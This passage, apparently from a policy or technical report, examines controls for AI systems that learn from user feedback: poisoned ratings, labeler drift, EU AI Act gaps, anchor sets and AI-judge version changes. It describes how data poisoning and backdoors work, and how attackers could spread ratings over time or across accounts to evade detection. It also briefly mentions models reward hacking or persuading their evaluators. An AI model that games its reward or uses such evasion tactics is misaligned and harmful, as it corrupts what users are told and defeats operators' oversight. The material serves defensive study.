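The people making these arguments don't all propose the same controls. Barez and Pacchiardi's group mainly want better ways to evaluate a changing model. Goemans and colleagues want governance to extend beyond the model, and treat continual learning as one of several possible future problems. They suggest monitoring after release could reduce the danger, but add that "much will depend on how continual learning is operationalised".

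A poisoning attack could spread to all users if the model pools everyone's feedback, but could be confined to the attacker's own copy if the model updates separately for each user. With separate copies, though, the operator would have thousands of models to check, with little feedback on each.

The monitoring that Goemans and colleagues describe would also miss many feedback problems. They suggest retesting deployed models when new techniques emerge, following public leaderboards and sharing information about threats. These measures could reveal that people have found a way to make a model more capable, but someone would also have to look at the labels to notice, for example, that moderators' standards had changed since January.

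Language models mostly don't learn in use, so critics might call it premature to design controls for them. Goemans and colleagues answer a similar objection to their wider proposals by arguing that waiting for current methods to fail would leave institutions unprepared. Barez himself thinks continual learning at scale is still fairly far off for frontier models. For those models, the case for controls on the feedback loop is mainly precautionary. Recommendation and fraud-detection systems already learn from use, so their operators face the problem now.

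Operators who want to monitor deployed systems have few settled methods to follow. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held three workshops with practitioners and reviewed the literature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) presents the findings. According to NIST, it sorts monitoring into categories and describes the gaps, barriers and open questions. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that the agency considers the field fragmented despite growing demand. This makes it harder for customers or regulators to compare different operators' monitoring.

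### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in explicitly addressing feedback loops. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as amended in July 2026. Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn. Providers must design them to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any remaining feedback loops with appropriate mitigation measures. Article 15(5) requires protection against attacks, including data poisoning where appropriate.

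The Act covers the four failures unevenly:

| Failure | What the Act covers | What it leaves to interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback poisoning | Article 15(5) names attacks that try to manipulate the training data. | The paragraph begins with "unauthorised third parties". A customer with a genuine account may be authorized to leave ratings, including false ones. |
| Labeler drift | Article 10(2)(c) includes annotation and labeling in data governance. | The Act doesn't mention labelers' standards changing over time. |
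| Reward hacking | Article 10(2)(d) requires attention to what the data are supposed to measure. | The Act doesn't mention systems that raise a score without achieving its purpose. |
| Self-reinforcing error | Article 15(4) names feedback loops, and Article 10(2)(f) requires extra attention to bias where outputs influence later inputs. | "Biased" may not cover every repeated error, such as consistently overlooking one kind of fracture. |

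Some of the Act's wording also fits a model that is fixed at release better than one that keeps learning. The Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation before release. Article 17 requires procedures for data labeling and other data operations that take place "before and for the purpose of" putting a system on the market or into service. A provider could argue that this doesn't cover labels it collects a year after release. A regulator could answer that Article 15(1) requires consistent accuracy and robustness throughout the life cycle, and that a provider can hardly ensure this without checking the new labels.

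Monitoring after release fills part of the gap. Article 72 covers this post-market monitoring, which Article 3(25) defines as collecting and reviewing experience from use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Recital 155, in its 2024 wording, calls it key to addressing risks from systems that continue to learn. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties. Article 9, however, requires the provider to use the monitoring data to look for new risks.

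The Act requires the provider to keep the automatically generated logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, generally at least six months. Six months may be too short for a feedback loop. If a false label entered the training data fourteen months ago, the logs from that time may have been deleted, so an investigator might see the resulting error but not how it began. The Act also doesn't explicitly require logs to record which feedback changed which version of the system.

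The Act sets no limit on how far a model may drift and no minimum number of labels to recheck. It leaves most technical detail to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write. A provider that follows these standards is presumed to conform. Where they don't cover all the relevant requirements, Article 17 requires the provider to document how else it will meet them. Until a standard or a regulator clarifies what "appropriate mitigation measures" means, two providers could interpret it very differently.

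None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The July 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For some products, the Commission may limit particular requirements where other EU law already gives equal or better protection. Aircraft equipment remains largely under aviation law, and an ordinary shop's support assistant generally isn't high-risk.

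### The case for never stopping

Behdin and colleagues think that freezing a model often creates the danger it is meant to prevent, because a fixed model either gets worse as conditions change or depends on people to notice and intervene. They think a system that keeps adapting can correct its mistakes sooner.

They limit this claim to what they call *measurable deployment*. The problem must be too complex for the system to find the best possible policy with its capacity and resources, and the system must keep receiving a reward signal that shows how well it is doing. A program that has solved checkers, for example, gains nothing by learning more. They advise operators to ask, before investing in continual learning, whether feedback continues after release, whether performance falls without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. If all three answers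 are yes, the operator is losing performance by keeping the model fixed.

Whether a model stops learning or continues can depend simply on its *step size*, which determines how far each piece of feedback moves the weights. If the step size shrinks to zero, later evidence can't change the model, but as long as it stays above zero, the model keeps adjusting to new evidence. In a simulation of a pendulum whose joint gradually rusts, Behdin and colleagues found that a fixed policy failed as friction built up, while a continual learner kept working. This result supports their point about decay but doesn't show what would happen if somebody tampered with the reward.

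Behdin and colleagues propose several safeguards for live systems, intended "to make adaptation safer than stagnation". They recommend that operators monitor performance, changes in the data and compliance with safety limits, and keep a fallback policy ready in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. Operators should also run switchback experiments both before and after release. During development, they should deliberately change the rewards or distort the observations to see whether the system can cope.

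These safeguards overlap with the controls that the third position supports. The disagreement is about who decides when the model changes, and how quickly. Behdin and colleagues want the learner to choose when and how to update without waiting for people. They also recommend short paths from feedback to weights, and treating saved models as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts". Update gates and rollback both require distinct versions, either to test or to restore. A fallback policy would let the operator switch to something safe after a failure, but it wouldn't show which feedback caused the failure.

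Controls can also make learning worse. If Cursor held its feedback for a day of checks, the reactions would be 12 to 16 versions old, and its training method needs reactions to the current version. More generally, suppose performance falls by *d* points for each week since the training data were collected. If the operator retrains every *T* weeks and checks each update for *D* weeks before release, the average loss is

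d × (T/2 + D)

For a fraud model that loses one point of accuracy a week and is retrained weekly, a two-day check before each update raises the average accuracy loss from 0.5 to about 0.8 points. That may be acceptable if the check often catches bad updates, but not if it almost never does. The same delay has almost no effect on accuracy for a runway camera whose surroundings barely change.

A filter may also throw away good feedback. If a thousand customers complain about the same faulty kettle in one afternoon, their complaints may look like a coordinated attack. Discarding them would prevent the assistant from learning about the fault when customers most need it to.

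Behdin and colleagues accept that bad feedback would undermine their case. They limit it to cases where the signal "exists and can be trusted", and give the example of a worn sensor that corrupts the learning. But they also list click-through rates among the reliable signals that operators fail to use. A service can record a click accurately and still misinterpret it, as with the viewer who chose a war film because the service offered her little else. Someone has to establish that the feedback can be trusted and keep checking it, which is much of what loop controls are for.

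### Five questions that divide the positions

1. *Can operators catch poisoned feedback before the system learns from it?* If they usually can, learning from the public becomes much easier to defend. If they can't, they need to restrict who contributes or how much anyone's feedback counts.
2. *Can operators hold labelers' standards steady?* Advance approval depends on labels meaning the same thing in later versions as they did in the first. Continual learning needs a stable standard too, unless the operator has deliberately changed it.
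3. *Does live use expose reward hacking or hide it?* Behdin and colleagues expect real outcomes to correct a system. Supporters of loop controls worry that a system can learn to produce the outcomes that its operator measures.
4. *Can a system detect errors that its own outputs create?* If it can, faster learning may repair those errors. If it can't, people need to collect some evidence that the system hasn't influenced.
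5. *Is testing every update enough?* If a good update gate catches the damage whatever its cause, operators have less reason to inspect the feedback. If bad updates can pass, they need to check both the feedback and the model.

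## Whether poisoned feedback can be caught before it is learned

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from conversations. Users got Tay to post racist messages, partly by telling it to repeat them, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. The problem was noticeable without special monitoring because the posts were public. Poisoned ratings are harder to spot because each one looks like any other rating and has no effect until the next round of training. Even then, the effect may appear only in answers to a few questions that the company doesn't think to test.

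By 2024, several research groups had corrupted language models by poisoning the preference data that developers use for training. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, note that these attacks typically assumed an attacker who controlled both the question and the answer. They tested a weaker attacker, a customer with an ordinary account who can only ask questions and rate the replies. The EU AI Act's wording on poisoning may not cover this kind of attacker.

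### What an ordinary user's ratings can change

The researchers used open models with 7 billion weights and simulated a log of 2,000 feedback items. A public dataset stood in for ordinary users and supplied 90% of the log. In the other 10%, an attacker approved answers that contained a false claim, such as the existence of an invented animal. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement, the model chose the false one 5% of the time before training on this log and 51% or 65% of the time afterward, depending on how closely the poisoned conversations matched the test question. Its score on a short general-knowledge benchmark stayed around 60%.

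Poisoned feedback still affected the model when mixed with far more ordinary feedback. In a second experiment, on false financial news, the researchers mixed 100 poisoned items with 10,000 clean ones, and the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any poison. The baseline was 34% because small models often guess wrong on such questions.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. Asked an open question about the invented animal or the financial news, it answered as it had before training, even when 40% of the 5,000 training items were poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned items out of 10,000, it repeated the false claims in only 16% of its answers. The exception was code, where the model included an insecure setting in 60% of its programs after training on 200 poisoned items out of 2,000. The researchers suggest that it is easier to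 make a model favor something it already knows than to replace its knowledge with a new claim.

The training method also made a large difference. The main experiments used a method that learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Under *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers, the corresponding figures were only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. The paper calls the two methods' results comparable, but 11% is far below the main method's 51%. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap for a different attack. With 10% of the pairs poisoned under DPO, two models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all of the poisoned pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their written answers to new questions.

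One possible explanation is that DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, but not necessarily likely overall. If the preferred answer's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.5% while the rejected answer's falls from 1% to 0.1%, the preferred answer is now five times as likely as the rejected one, but the model still almost never writes it.

Hillel and colleagues show that ordinary ratings can plant a false preference in a small model. They used simulated logs rather than a live service, and they couldn't test any private safeguards in commercial systems. How often this would work against a large commercial model is unknown.

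### The number of poisoned items matters more than their share

A large service may not be safer just because each false rating is a smaller part of its data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch and added documents that taught them to write gibberish after a particular phrase. Hidden behavior that appears only in response to a trigger is called a *backdoor*. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create it, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

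The pattern was the same when the researchers fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller dataset). Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success. These attackers wrote the training examples themselves, which someone who only rates answers can't do. But Hillel and colleagues also found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings.

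A percentage cap on each account's influence therefore becomes less protective as a service grows. The 0.01% cap in the earlier example allows an account one item out of 10,000 but 1,000 out of 10 million. At the larger service, a single account could supply ten times the poison in the financial-news experiment without reaching its cap. Operators should instead cap each account at a fixed number of items, whatever the size of the service.

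The results also weaken the common advice to add clean data so that it outnumbers a small amount of poison. This advice appears in *Development-time threats*, a guide from OWASP, a nonprofit that specializes in software security. Adding clean data may help in some cases, and Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data alone slowly weakened a backdoor. But an operator can't assume that a growing dataset will dilute an attack.

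A different training method might make a large user base more of an advantage. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) describes one with a mathematical limit on how likely false preferences are to change the final model. Under that limit, the number of preferences an attacker must control in each round grows with the square root of the number of users. With 100 times as many users, an attacker would need about 10 times as many false preferences. The guarantee applies only to that method, not to ordinary preference training.

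### What averages and slow alarms miss

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, followed individual facts while models with up to 7 billion weights continued training. The training texts covered 52 facts in many different styles, and in some of the texts a plausible falsehood replaced the truth. For example, the tiger replaced the cheetah as the fastest animal. The researchers measured which answer each model preferred:

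Δ = log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

A positive Δ means that the model is more likely to give the true answer than the false one. The models gave the false answer 27% to 33% of the time when half the texts were false, and more than 55% of the time when at least 90% were false.

When only 10% of the texts were false, the average Δ stayed positive even though the model had come to prefer the falsehood on some facts. An operator who tracks one accuracy figure for all product questions could miss similar errors. If the assistant gets one of 500 product facts wrong, its accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, even if that fact is whether a heater is safe in a bathroom.

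A model's preferences also tended to stay stable for a long time and then switch quickly. Suppose accuracy on a topic stays at 98% for months and then drops to 15% in one update. An alarm that requires three weeks of falling accuracy won't go off until customers have been using the bad version for weeks. The operator needs to check each important fact in each new version before release. Stable accuracy also doesn't prove that the feedback is clean, because poisoned feedback may not have had a visible effect yet.

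Measuring Δ may provide an earlier warning than checking answers. If a model gives "cheetah" a probability of 60% and "tiger" 10%, Δ is about 1.8. If those probabilities move to 40% and 30%, Δ falls to about 0.3, but the most likely answer is still correct. It is uncertain how much warning this would give, because the preferences often switched suddenly. The experiment also used texts entirely about the tested facts, which is far more concentrated than ordinary feedback, so its results can't be used to estimate how long answers would stay correct while Δ fell in a live service.

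### Checking feedback before training

Suppose a competitor wants the support assistant to tell customers that a certain kettle is a fire hazard. The competitor plans to submit 100 ratings approving answers that say so. The service normally receives 10,000 ratings a week. Of these, 80% are positive, and only about 20 ratings concern this kettle.

The operator first needs a *source record* for every item, containing the account, the time, the conversation, the version of the model that answered, and each step that turned the rating into training data. OWASP includes such records and data versioning among its standard quality controls. A source record doesn't expose an attack by itself, but the later checks and the removal of poisoned data during a rollback depend on it. OWASP also recommends keeping training data in separate areas with restricted access, which would make it harder for an intruder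 to alter ratings after customers submit them.

The operator then caps each account's influence. If an account can contribute at most three ratings a month on any one product, the competitor needs 34 accounts to submit all 100 in a month. If only verified buyers' ratings count and the kettle costs $40, the competitor also has to spend $1,360 on kettles. The cap also rules out the single user with hundreds of ratings in Hillel and colleagues' experiments.

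Next, the operator looks for unusual concentrations. The overall approval rate is almost useless here. It rises from 80% to

(8,000 + 100) / (10,000 + 100) ≈ 80.2%

which is within the ordinary random variation of about 0.4 points. The count for the kettle, however, rises from 20 to 120. If ratings arrive independently, a weekly count of 20 typically varies by about √20, or 4.5, so the increase is more than 22 times the usual variation.

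A surge of feedback saying that a kettle catches fire doesn't prove an attack, since the kettle may really be catching fire. The operator can check whether the accounts that sent the feedback are new, rated the same conversations, used nearly identical wording or were all active within the same hour. OWASP suggests two thresholds, one for removing extreme items and another for sending moderately suspicious ones to an investigator.

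Investigations take time, so the operator should quarantine new feedback, for example by keeping it out of training for two weeks. Meanwhile, the product team can test the kettle and the fraud team can examine the accounts. Like any check before an update, the delay makes the system somewhat less accurate.

The operator can check what a new version has learned by asking it a fixed set of probe questions, written in advance for topics where a false answer would do the most harm, such as product safety and refunds. The set should include both open questions and questions that offer a choice between a true and a false answer. Those that offer a choice are probably more sensitive to poisoning, because the poisoned models described above often favored a false answer that they rarely wrote on their own.

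The operator should compare the results with those of an approved reference version, because small changes can add up. If the assistant becomes half a percentage point less likely each week to refuse a dangerous request, an alarm set at one point per update will never go off, even though the total decline after a year is 26 points. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) proposes avoiding this problem by recording how the released model responds to a set of harmful inputs and measuring all later changes against those responses. This defense needs no outside examples of safe answers, but someone has to supply the harmful inputs, so it may miss a danger that nobody thought to include.

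If the kettle ratings still look suspicious, the operator can train one version with them and one without, then give both versions the probe questions. OWASP lists a related technique called Reject on Negative Impact, which measures how individual samples affect a model's performance. The choice of measurement is crucial because a comparison of general performance would probably have missed Hillel and colleagues' poison, which barely changed their benchmark scores. The test should also cover all the feedback on the kettle since the last approved version, because models can switch suddenly and one week's ratings might show no effect by themselves.

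Trial training is practical for small models, since each of Hillel and colleagues' runs took less than an hour on one high-end processor. Testing every account's contribution this way would still take far too much computing time, so the operator has to find the suspicious batch before running a trial.

### How an attacker who spreads out would fare

The kettle campaign is easy to detect because all the ratings arrive in one week. If the competitor instead sends five a week for 20 weeks, the weekly count rises only from 20 to 25, which is well within normal variation. A cumulative count works better because the excess adds up. After eight weeks, the operator would expect 160 ratings but would have received 200. That excess of 40 is slightly more than three times the usual variation of √160, or about 12.6, and the competitor still has 60 of its 100 ratings left to send.

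If only one extra rating arrives each week, even the cumulative count fails to reveal the poisoning. After 100 weeks, the operator would have 2,100 ratings instead of the expected 2,000, an excess of only about 2.2 times the usual variation. The kettle could easily have become that much more popular for innocent reasons.

It is less certain whether such slow poisoning would work. Souly and colleagues found that the spacing of poisoned examples made little difference within a training run. But they didn't spread the examples over 100 separate updates, where the clean data in between might weaken the poison's effect.

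An attacker can also hide false ratings in a topic that receives many real ones. A product that receives 2,000 ratings a week could receive 100 more without attracting attention, since that too is only about 2.2 times the usual variation. Splitting the product's ratings into narrower subjects, such as fire safety and delivery, would make the campaign easier to detect but also produce more false alarms. An operator that watches 5,000 subjects and investigates every count more than three standard deviations above normal can expect about seven false alarms a week by chance.

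Spreading ratings across many accounts also gets around the cap and weakens checks that compare raters with one another. The best evidence on this comes from X's Community Notes, in which volunteers write and rate corrections to posts. Its algorithm tries to separate a note's quality from its raters' habits by modeling each rating as

r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

where μ is the general tendency to give good ratings, iᵤ is the rater's leniency, iₙ is the note's helpfulness, and fᵤfₙ shows how far the rater's and the note's viewpoints agree. A note therefore needs support from people with different viewpoints. The algorithm also discards raters who agree with its final decisions less than two-thirds of the time.

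Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated 10,750 people rating 20,000 notes and ran this algorithm on the ratings. Some of the raters consistently voted down helpful notes. The filter generally removed these raters when they made up less than 10% of the total, but it failed at about 12%. At that share, they had shifted the consensus that the filter used to judge them, and the algorithm published no helpful notes.

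Raters who targeted only one viewpoint began to have an effect at about 5% and blocked every helpful note from that side at about 20%. Notes from the other side were unaffected. The published share of targeted notes fell from around 20% to around 1%. This drop could serve as an alarm, but only if the operator knew which notes belonged to which side, and the algorithm's own estimates of this can be inaccurate. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend an outside check on viewpoints.

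### Recent tests of content filters

An operator can check the content of feedback for poison, instead of checking who sent it and when. Tests suggest that this isn't reliable against a skilled attacker. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created poisoned data that survived 11 defenses, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. They claim that even someone who knows exactly how the poison entered the dataset can't filter it out. They recommend supplementing data filters with audits of the trained model and methods that examine its inner workings.

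Preference data for models that handle images and text have a similar weakness. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), two of the filters tested found only a small fraction of the poisoned samples. Distorting the images before training could force the attacker to use more poisoned data, but it didn't protect the models reliably.

Both attacks change the training examples themselves. A customer who can only rate answers has less freedom, because the operator's own model wrote the text. A service that also learns from customers' edits loses that protection, since an edit lets the customer write part of the training example. An operator could reasonably accept ratings from the public but edits only from its own staff.

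Operators therefore have a good chance of catching a hurried campaign on a quiet topic, but will probably miss a patient attacker with many accounts, especially one who plants a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the probe questions. A public service shouldn't depend on detection alone, and can also limit what feedback can change. For example, the support assistant could learn its tone from customers' ratings but take safety information from a database that only the product team can edit.

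### Privacy and honest minorities

Using these controls means the operator has to know more about its customers. Linking 34 accounts to one competitor may require device identifiers, network addresses or payment details, and a conversation about a broken kettle may include someone's home address. The operator could replace account names with codes, store the key separately and delete the device data when the quarantine ends. But if it deletes the data after two weeks, it will have trouble tracing a campaign that lasts 20 weeks.

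The controls can also remove honest feedback. OWASP warns that filters may discard rare but valid samples and make the model less accurate. Suppose a service sees 200 surges in feedback a year, 10 of them attacks. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest surges will flag 9 attacks and 19 honest surges. If the operator deletes everything flagged, about two-thirds of the deleted surges will be honest.

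The people most at risk of having honest feedback mistaken for poisoned feedback are those whose experience differs from the majority's. For example, 3% of customers might use screen readers, which read pages aloud, and the assistant might start putting its answers in tables that this software can't read. Their complaints will look suspicious because they focus on one subject, contradict most other ratings, and many may arrive together after a post on a forum for blind users. A rule like the one in Community Notes, which drops raters who often disagree with the outcome, could discard all of these customers' feedback.

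Even a filter with no political or commercial purpose can change what a model learns. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets of human judgments and found that, for 18.6% of prompts, excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful. They argue that many inconsistent answers never expressed a real preference, so the new verdicts may be better. But an operator that applies such a filter automatically is making a large decision about whose judgments count, perhaps without realizing it.

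Holding suspicious feedback for review does less damage than deleting it, and the reviewer can often check whether the complaint is true without investigating who made it. An employee who opens the assistant with a screen reader can confirm the problem with the tables in a few minutes, even if some of the accounts that reported it are fake.

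## Whether labelers' standards can be held steady

If labelers' standards drift, feedback can become unreliable even when nobody is attacking the system, because a model that keeps learning from the labels will drift with them. The operator may not notice, because operators usually check whether labelers agree with one another, and labelers can still agree when the whole team's standards have shifted in the same direction.

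### How people's standards move

Labeling is repetitive, and people get tired of it or used to it. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers of Setswana labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets over about ten weeks. Their agreement, measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last, but across all the batches it was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" by convention. Two of the three also began to give the same label in longer runs, which suggests that they were paying less attention to each tweet.

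Fatigue may not fully explain the fall in agreement. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three people labeled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 on tweets they labeled more than a day apart. They labeled the later batches further apart in time, partly because they were students with deadlines. The near-perfect agreement within a minute could also mean that they sometimes sat together and talked, although the software hid their labels from each other. The fall in agreement shows that their labels diverged, but not that any of them became stricter.

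A labeler's accuracy can also change within a single sitting. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each labeled 200 images in order. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but the paper describes one worker who improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined before partly recovering. The researchers chose examples that showed drift, so these don't indicate how common it is.

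Labelers' standards can shift when the mix of cases changes, even if the labelers are fresh. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, these participants were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Participants whose mix stayed the same didn't shift.

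Participants applied the label "blue" more broadly as blue dots became rarer, and this shift was hard to prevent. It still appeared when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer. Asking participants to be consistent did not reduce the shift, but also offering $10 to the five most consistent people made it somewhat smaller. When blue dots became more common instead, participants applied the label more narrowly. In the last of the seven studies, 84 students acted as a research ethics board. They rejected more of the ambiguous proposals as clearly unethical ones fell from a third of the total to about 4%.

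These results matter for a continuously learning system because its success can change the mix of cases its labelers see. If a moderation model removes most serious insults before people see them, the moderators may start to label mild rudeness as insults, and the next version will learn to remove that too. But all 342 participants in the seven studies were Harvard students doing short laboratory tasks, and other tasks can produce the opposite effect, so an operator can't safely assume which way labelers' standards will move. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that in visual search, people usually miss more targets when targets are rare, and become less willing to count an ambiguous item as one. A radiologist who rarely sees a fracture might therefore start overlooking faint ones.

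The organization can cause drift as well. It rewrites the guidelines deliberately, but labels drift unintentionally if some labelers keep using the old version or if they interpret a vague new sentence differently. Turnover can also shift the pool's standard, even if no individual labeler's standard changes. If ten labelers each approve 40% of replies and the company replaces three of them with people who approve 60%, the pool's rate rises to 46%.

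Labelers who see an AI system's suggested label before choosing their own may also come to rely on it, as the radiologists in the wrist-fracture plan might. This can feed the model's mistakes back into its training and inflate the measured agreement between labelers. If two labelers normally agree on 90% of items but both accept the suggestion without checking it on the same 30%, their agreement rises to 93%. The operator can check for this by hiding the suggestion on a random share of items.

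Deliberate mislabeling by raters is a form of data poisoning, and a model that learns to persuade its evaluators is engaging in a form of reward hacking. Both problems need remedies other than holding labelers' standards steady.

### What exam boards have learned

Exam boards have a similar problem, because this year's essays should get the marks they would have received last year. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed raters who marked the writing section of a national English exam between 2002 and 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency varied over time, so it was difficult to predict from one exam how a rater would mark the next.

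Raters' standards can shift without much effect on test scores. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarizes research, published in 2019, in which raters had become slightly stricter on some aspects of essays and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on students' scaled scores was less than one point, on tests with ranges of 432 to 582 points. Measurement Inc. is in the business of scoring exams and so has an interest in favorable findings, but the study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

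One likely reason for the small effect is that a student's score combines many judgments, so some of the changes in raters' standards cancel out. A company with three labelers can't count on this, especially if they all see the same changing mix of cases.

### Why agreement between labelers is not enough

The standard measure of agreement between two labelers is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

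κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two labelers review the support assistant's replies. In the first month, each calls 40% of them acceptable, and they agree on 90%. If they had chosen at random at those rates, they would both have said "acceptable" 16% of the time and both "unacceptable" 36% of the time, so chance agreement is 52%. Kappa is

(0.90 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.79

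In the second month they review replies of the same quality and again agree on 90%, but now each calls 60% acceptable. Chance agreement is 36% + 16%, which is 52% again, so kappa is still 0.79 even though the standard has moved by 20 points.

Kappa is more useful for comparing a labeler's new labels with her own earlier ones. Suppose she approved 40% of last month's replies and, on relabeling them, approves the same ones plus another 20% of the total. She agrees with herself on 80% of the replies, chance agreement is 48%, and kappa is only 0.62. If she had instead changed 20% of her labels carelessly while still approving 40% overall, kappa would have been almost the same, at 0.58. Kappa therefore reveals a problem but not whether her standard has loosened or she has been careless, so the operator also has to check the approval rate.

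### Measuring the standard with an anchor set

An *anchor set* is a fixed set of items with settled labels that people relabel at intervals. Exam boards use a version of it when they reuse a question and need to know whether the new raters have drifted from the original scoring. The new raters mark papers from the first occasion, and the board compares their scores with the original ones (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022, *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*). Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, examine further statistics for this comparison.

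For the support assistant, a panel of experienced staff could decide the labels of several hundred old replies and write down its reasons. Labelers would then receive these replies mixed in with their ordinary work. They shouldn't be able to tell which replies are anchors, because they may take more care with an item they know is a test. They also shouldn't see the old label or an AI suggestion.

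The anchor set should include borderline replies, because in Levari and colleagues' experiments the shift appeared in the middle of the range, and nobody started calling the purplest dots blue. The set also needs a random sample of ordinary replies, because borderline replies alone would exaggerate how much the shift affects everyday labels. The operator should keep all the anchors out of the training data.

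The size of the set determines which shifts the operator can see. With 400 anchor items a month and an approval rate of 40%, the standard error, which is the typical random variation in the monthly rate, is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 400) ≈ 2.4 percentage points

A shift of two standard errors is unlikely to be chance. How large that is in practice depends on what the operator compares:

| Comparison | Standard error | Shift that would stand out |
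|---|---|---|
| One month's 400 items with a known long-run rate of 40% | 2.4 points | About 5 points |
| Two months with 400 different items each | 3.5 points | About 7 points |
| The same 400 items in two months, with 35 labels changed | 1.5 points | About 3 points |

Any of these would easily reveal the 20-point shift in the kappa example. However, a real 5-point shift would cross the first limit only about half the time. A shift would have to be about 7 points for the operator to have an 80% chance of catching it in one month.

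Reusing the same items is more sensitive because only the changed labels add noise. The number 35 comes from *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a figure of speech in research papers. The study hid 80 repeat items in the work of two annotators, who marked some of the items "annoying". One annotator moved 7 of the 80 into or out of that category, and the same rate would give 35 changes in 400 items.

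The other annotator's labels show why a few repeats are not enough. That annotator labeled the two batches on different days and called 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. But only two of the 80 repeated items changed to "annoying" and none changed from it, which could easily be chance. To detect drift in a rare label, an operator needs many more repeats or an anchor set with more of the rare cases.

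A *control chart* makes the monthly results easier to judge by plotting each one against limits, usually set three standard errors from the expected rate (about 33% and 47% in this example). Slow drift can stay inside those limits for months, so the operator should also look for runs of results on the same side of the expected rate. Without drift, seven months in a row above 40% would happen less than 1% of the time.

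The operator needs a chart for the pool and one for each labeler, because the pool's chart won't move if one person becomes 15 points stricter and another becomes 15 points more lenient. But if ten people share the 400 items, each labels only 40, and the standard error for one person is 7.7 points. With one month of data, the operator could detect only shifts of about 15 points or more. Combining three months lowers that threshold to about 9 points but delays the warning.

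To find the cause, the operator needs each label's source record to include the labeler, the date, the guideline version, and whether an AI suggestion was visible.

| Possible cause | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Fatigue or habit | A labeler's anchor results change late in a shift or over several months. |
| Rewritten guidelines | Anchor results jump when a new version takes effect. |
| Turnover | New labelers differ from established ones, whose own results are steady. |
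| Changing mix of cases | Approval of ordinary items changes. Anchor results change only if the new mix has also moved the standard. |
| Reliance on AI suggestions | Labels match the suggestion more often when labelers can see it. |
| New version of an AI judge | Scores for stored answers change on the day of the switch. |

### AI judges drift when their version changes

Many companies now use a language model for some of the labeling. The model doesn't get tired, but its standard can change suddenly when the provider releases a new version.

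In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review papers submitted to a major machine-learning conference before the conference released its decisions. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share rated acceptable fell by 52 percentage points from Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) to Claude Opus 5.5 (released in September). No paper went from unacceptable to acceptable. In a smaller sample, Guo told both versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted, and the shares they rated acceptable still differed by 79 points.

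The two versions ranked 57 of the papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, so a comparison of rankings would have looked fairly reassuring even though their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. Part of the difference may be that the newer version reviewed papers more thoroughly. Its critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older one, and another AI model found that the papers supported similar shares of them (83% and 87%). Even if a new version reviews papers better, it can damage the training data if the operator keeps a cutoff chosen for the old one.

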